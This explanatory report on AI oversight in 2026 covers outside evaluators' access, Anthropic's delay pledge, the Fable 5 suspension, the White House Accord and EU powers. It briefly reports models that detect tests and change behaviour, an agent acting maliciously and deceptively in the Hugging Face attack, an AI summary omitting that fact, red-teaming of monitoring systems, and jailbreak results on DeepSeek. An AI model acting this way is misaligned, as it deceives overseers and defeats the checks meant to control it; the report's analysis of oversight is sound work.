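If, as METR estimates, Anthropic now makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in six months, a six-week delay gives up only a small part of what it has gained. Outsiders also cannot easily tell when the training would have started without the announcement. But a company that sets a minimum delay and a condition for extending it at least gives people something to check.

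Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though other news may have contributed. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will abandon any developer that slows down alone. A year's delay would be a much harder test of that idea.

### How a broken promise could become a deception claim

Companies that act alone avoid the antitrust problem, but their public promises create a different legal risk. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Besides enforcing antitrust law, the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions.

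The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises this way. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by agreeing to an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn after the FTC accused it of violating that order. Ferguson said in August that the agency's AI cases have focused on companies that promise more in their marketing than their products deliver. A claim about safety could fall into that category.

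If a developer told hospitals that outside evaluators could examine every model it trains, and then hid one from the evaluators, the FTC would have a fairly strong case, because the statement was false and a hospital might have relied on it. A case based on a promise to delay training by six weeks would be harder. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or later falsely claimed to have waited. It would also struggle to show that customers cared about the delay, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's training schedule.

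A company that openly withdraws a promise is in a better legal position than one that secretly breaks it. Customers who signed contracts because of Anthropic's old pledge might have a complaint about the February change, but later customers could read the new policy before buying.

Deception cases could strengthen voluntary safety rules by giving the FTC a way to punish companies that only pretend to follow them. They could also discourage companies from making promises, because a developer that never promised to pause can't break that promise. The danger is greatest for a joint slowdown, because a developer that joined one could face an antitrust case if it kept its promise and a deception case if it didn't.

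### The call for binding law

Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on the same day he announced the delay. His outline would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, which the White House had also encouraged in a voluntary accord. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. The government could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved enough.

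A law like this would remove most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that had never joined a voluntary agreement. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes and discusses that sentence. In other passages it quotes, Amodei argues that states should remain free to adopt stricter rules in most areas, and that a company which obeys the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Both positions count against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants protection, since a company that did would normally ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits. Thezvi supports much of the proposal but doubts that the required risk reports would be hard to manipulate.

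David Sacks has argued the opposite since before either essay was published. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said in August 2026 that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences.

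His objection has some economic basis, because large companies can generally spread the fixed costs of regulation over more sales. In a hypothetical case, audits and evaluators that cost $20m a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20bn, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100m. Albergotti thinks that Clark and Amodei are sincere about the dangers, but a sincere proposal can still disadvantage their competitors.

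Amodei answered in August that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. Some parts of his November outline fit that description better than others. A limit on the most capable models would restrict Anthropic before smaller developers, which could use the time to catch up. Mandatory audits would favour Anthropic unless the law exempted small companies or paid for their tests. A capability threshold could help or hurt smaller developers, because they would escape it at first but would need expensive safeguards once they built a model that crossed it.

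OpenAI has also said it would accept legislation. In September Lehane supported a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He was also open to a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. Trump could veto either proposal, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him, as it did in 1986 when Reagan vetoed sanctions on South Africa.

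## Outside testing of AI models: who lets the inspectors in

The first step in Amodei's September plan was to let outside evaluators into AI companies. This needs no antitrust waiver because each developer can do it independently. By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with evaluators, but the developers kept control over much of what evaluators could see and some of what they could publish. A government can also keep testers out. For 18 days in June 2026, for example, the United States required an export licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models.

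### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and study how it responds. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some tests measure what a model can do, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. To measure hacking skill, evaluators need a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be capable of writing one. They also need the version customers will get, to test whether its safeguards work.

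Evaluators need enough time before release because rare misbehaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model cheats in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator with time for 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it happen. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Investigating an incident requires more than access to the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

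The table shows how a developer or a state could refuse each of these. Governments have not used most of the state's options against AI evaluators.

| What the evaluator needs | How a developer can refuse | How a state can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Leave them out of the contract | Require an export licence |
| Logs and training data | Call them trade secrets | Classify them or forbid their transfer abroad |
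| Interviews with staff | Punish employees who talk | Deny visas to foreign evaluators |
| Time before release | Hand over the model just before launch | Delay a permit until after launch |
| Freedom to publish | Demand approval or redactions | Declare the findings secret |

Even full access has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, a problem that access to their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training logs does not solve. A factory manager can also change conditions for an inspection, but a factory inspector has clearer things to check, such as whether the exits are unlocked.

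### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Any exception required an export licence, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

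CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It presumably could not tell which customers were foreign.

The government had apparently heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the information came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking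 the safeguards before launch.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available to the public again, and Mythos to a vetted group of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although American law did not generally require approval to release a model. Neither side explained what technical changes Anthropic had made.

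The government had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had said that an earlier version of Mythos was too good at hacking for a broad release, so a report that someone had defeated the safeguards was worth taking seriously. But the order gave no details of the threat, and the company had no hearing before the order took effect. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process based on technical facts.

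The order affected testers as well as customers. Read literally, it required a licence for the British officials who had tested Fable before its launch, and for any foreigner working for an American evaluator. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models. It lasted less than three weeks, so it probably did evaluators little harm. A longer order could end foreign testing of an American model even if the developer wanted the testing to continue.

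### What outsiders could examine in 2026

METR has done much of the published outside testing. It accepts no payment for assessing risks, but developers give it free access to their models. In March a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

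METR can also disagree with a developer in public. It reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the dangers of AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One reason was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and vague. The review is good evidence that developers who give METR access do not always get a favourable verdict. But METR published it in May, about three months after the report, and had no power to make Anthropic change anything.

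Government testers also depend largely on developers' cooperation. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by agreement. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Fable offline the same month, so developers may find it harder to refuse CAISI's requests for access. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later in June, it agreed to a government request to limit the model to a small group at first, but said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

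The inquiry into July's attack on Hugging Face shows how a developer can limit an outside investigation. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist work at its offices for six days. They took no payment. Their agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

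The investigators also could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The more than a thousand transcripts were all extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR (2026) calls "often-unreliable". Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One summary by the AI analyst left out that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

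Readers discussed these limits on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. One argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice let the team return for more data. According to Redwood, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. The findings are therefore useful evidence of what the agents did, but the public cannot judge from them whether OpenAI's defences were adequate.

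### Embedded evaluators since September

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might notice a problem before it becomes an incident. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Factory auditors paid by the suppliers they inspect have the same conflict of interest.

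Publication was harder to settle. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator may work for a competitor next. But details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

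On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, started at that level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

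OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for evidence that OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and that OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
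| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data, records and researchers |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Objecting to redactions | METR can challenge them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that managers skipped a safety test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and no record exists, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it weakens interviews where they are most useful, on matters that nobody wrote down.

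thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic. Apollo's terms support that criticism, because access to selected material for one study is much less than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its White House commitments and calls this only the first phase, so it may still keep the promise later.

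METR has better terms at Anthropic, but it still cannot see customer data, legal advice or, in general, the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners.

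Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could make interviews less useful even if the dismissals were justified.

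A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among the people they can safely tell.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

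1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

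Each company can pick its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and the quoted text neither requires anyone to publish the findings nor sets a deadline for repairs.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the pact has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the compliance condition used for the factories, L is the violator's loss. For a company that breaks its commitments under the pact, that loss is mainly damage to its reputation. The public may never learn of the violation, so the expected loss is small.

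A company that publicly claims to follow the Accord but doesn't might face the kind of deception case described in the previous section. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, says he will enforce existing laws strictly. He is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. By the end of October, the Force had scheduled its first meeting, on how existing liability laws might apply to AI. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027.

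The administration holds that government should work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The vice president argued this on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The case for this position is better than critics allow. Testing methods are immature, so a detailed mandate could force companies to keep running tests that researchers have already found useless. The Accord also allows for later laws: "it may make sense to codify these steps".

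Testing methods are immature, but that doesn't justify letting each company choose its own auditor or keep the results private. The government could require companies to publish results without prescribing a test. It was willing to intervene in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw a model even though there was no published standard for doing so. American developers therefore have few binding rules to follow before a release, but the government can still suddenly make them withdraw a model afterward.

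### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Five of the Accord's six companies had made similar promises to the previous administration. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to let outsiders test their models, protect the weights from theft, share information about risks and report their systems' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies could document that they had kept these promises.

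The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for each item if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it met that item. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 items (83%) and Apple lowest with four (13%), though Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

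The 16 companies scored lowest by far on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This is one of the more serious commitments because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a developer may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some companies on the list also develop few models of their own. But without published evidence, the promises are hard to rely on. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to monitor compliance, and they could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

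The new administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not undo the companies' commitments. These were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, which mostly has not happened at the federal level. The commitments therefore survive on paper, but the public has lost track of whether companies kept them, and it did not take government opposition for that to happen.

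Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's business and let the public verify the results. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by naming an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. But it does little to address Wang and colleagues' main criticism, which concerned public verification.

### Whether another government can open the door

The European Union has the strongest legal powers to demand information and access that developers do not volunteer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is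 higher.

These powers were only four months old in early December, too new to have much of a record. They apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they are much harder to use on a model that is used only inside an American laboratory, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The Commission will also need people who can do the testing. METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so the Commission may rely on some of the same few experts that the developers use.

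If Washington imposed another order like the one in June, a developer might also need an American licence to give European officials the access that European law requires. It could then have to choose between a European fine, an American penalty and withdrawing the model from Europe. Neither government appears to have forced that choice yet, but Chinese suppliers already face a similar one when foreign laws require information that Beijing forbids them to give.

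American states can act inside the host country. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A registry can help the public tell a qualified auditor from a consultant who favors the company, but a listed auditor still needs a right of access. The federal government may contest such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but a court can strike down the law and Congress can override it.

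Chinese models are in some ways easier for foreigners to test, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like. CAISI did not need Beijing's permission to evaluate DeepSeek's models, and it published its results in September 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI, as an American agency, has an interest in that result, but researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests on DeepSeek's models.

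Published weights do not give inspectors the training data, the company's internal logs, interviews with its staff or any information about models the developer has not released. In May, METR published a cross-industry report on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for it. No Chinese developer contributed, and one that wanted to join next time would have to consider China's new rules on sending information abroad.
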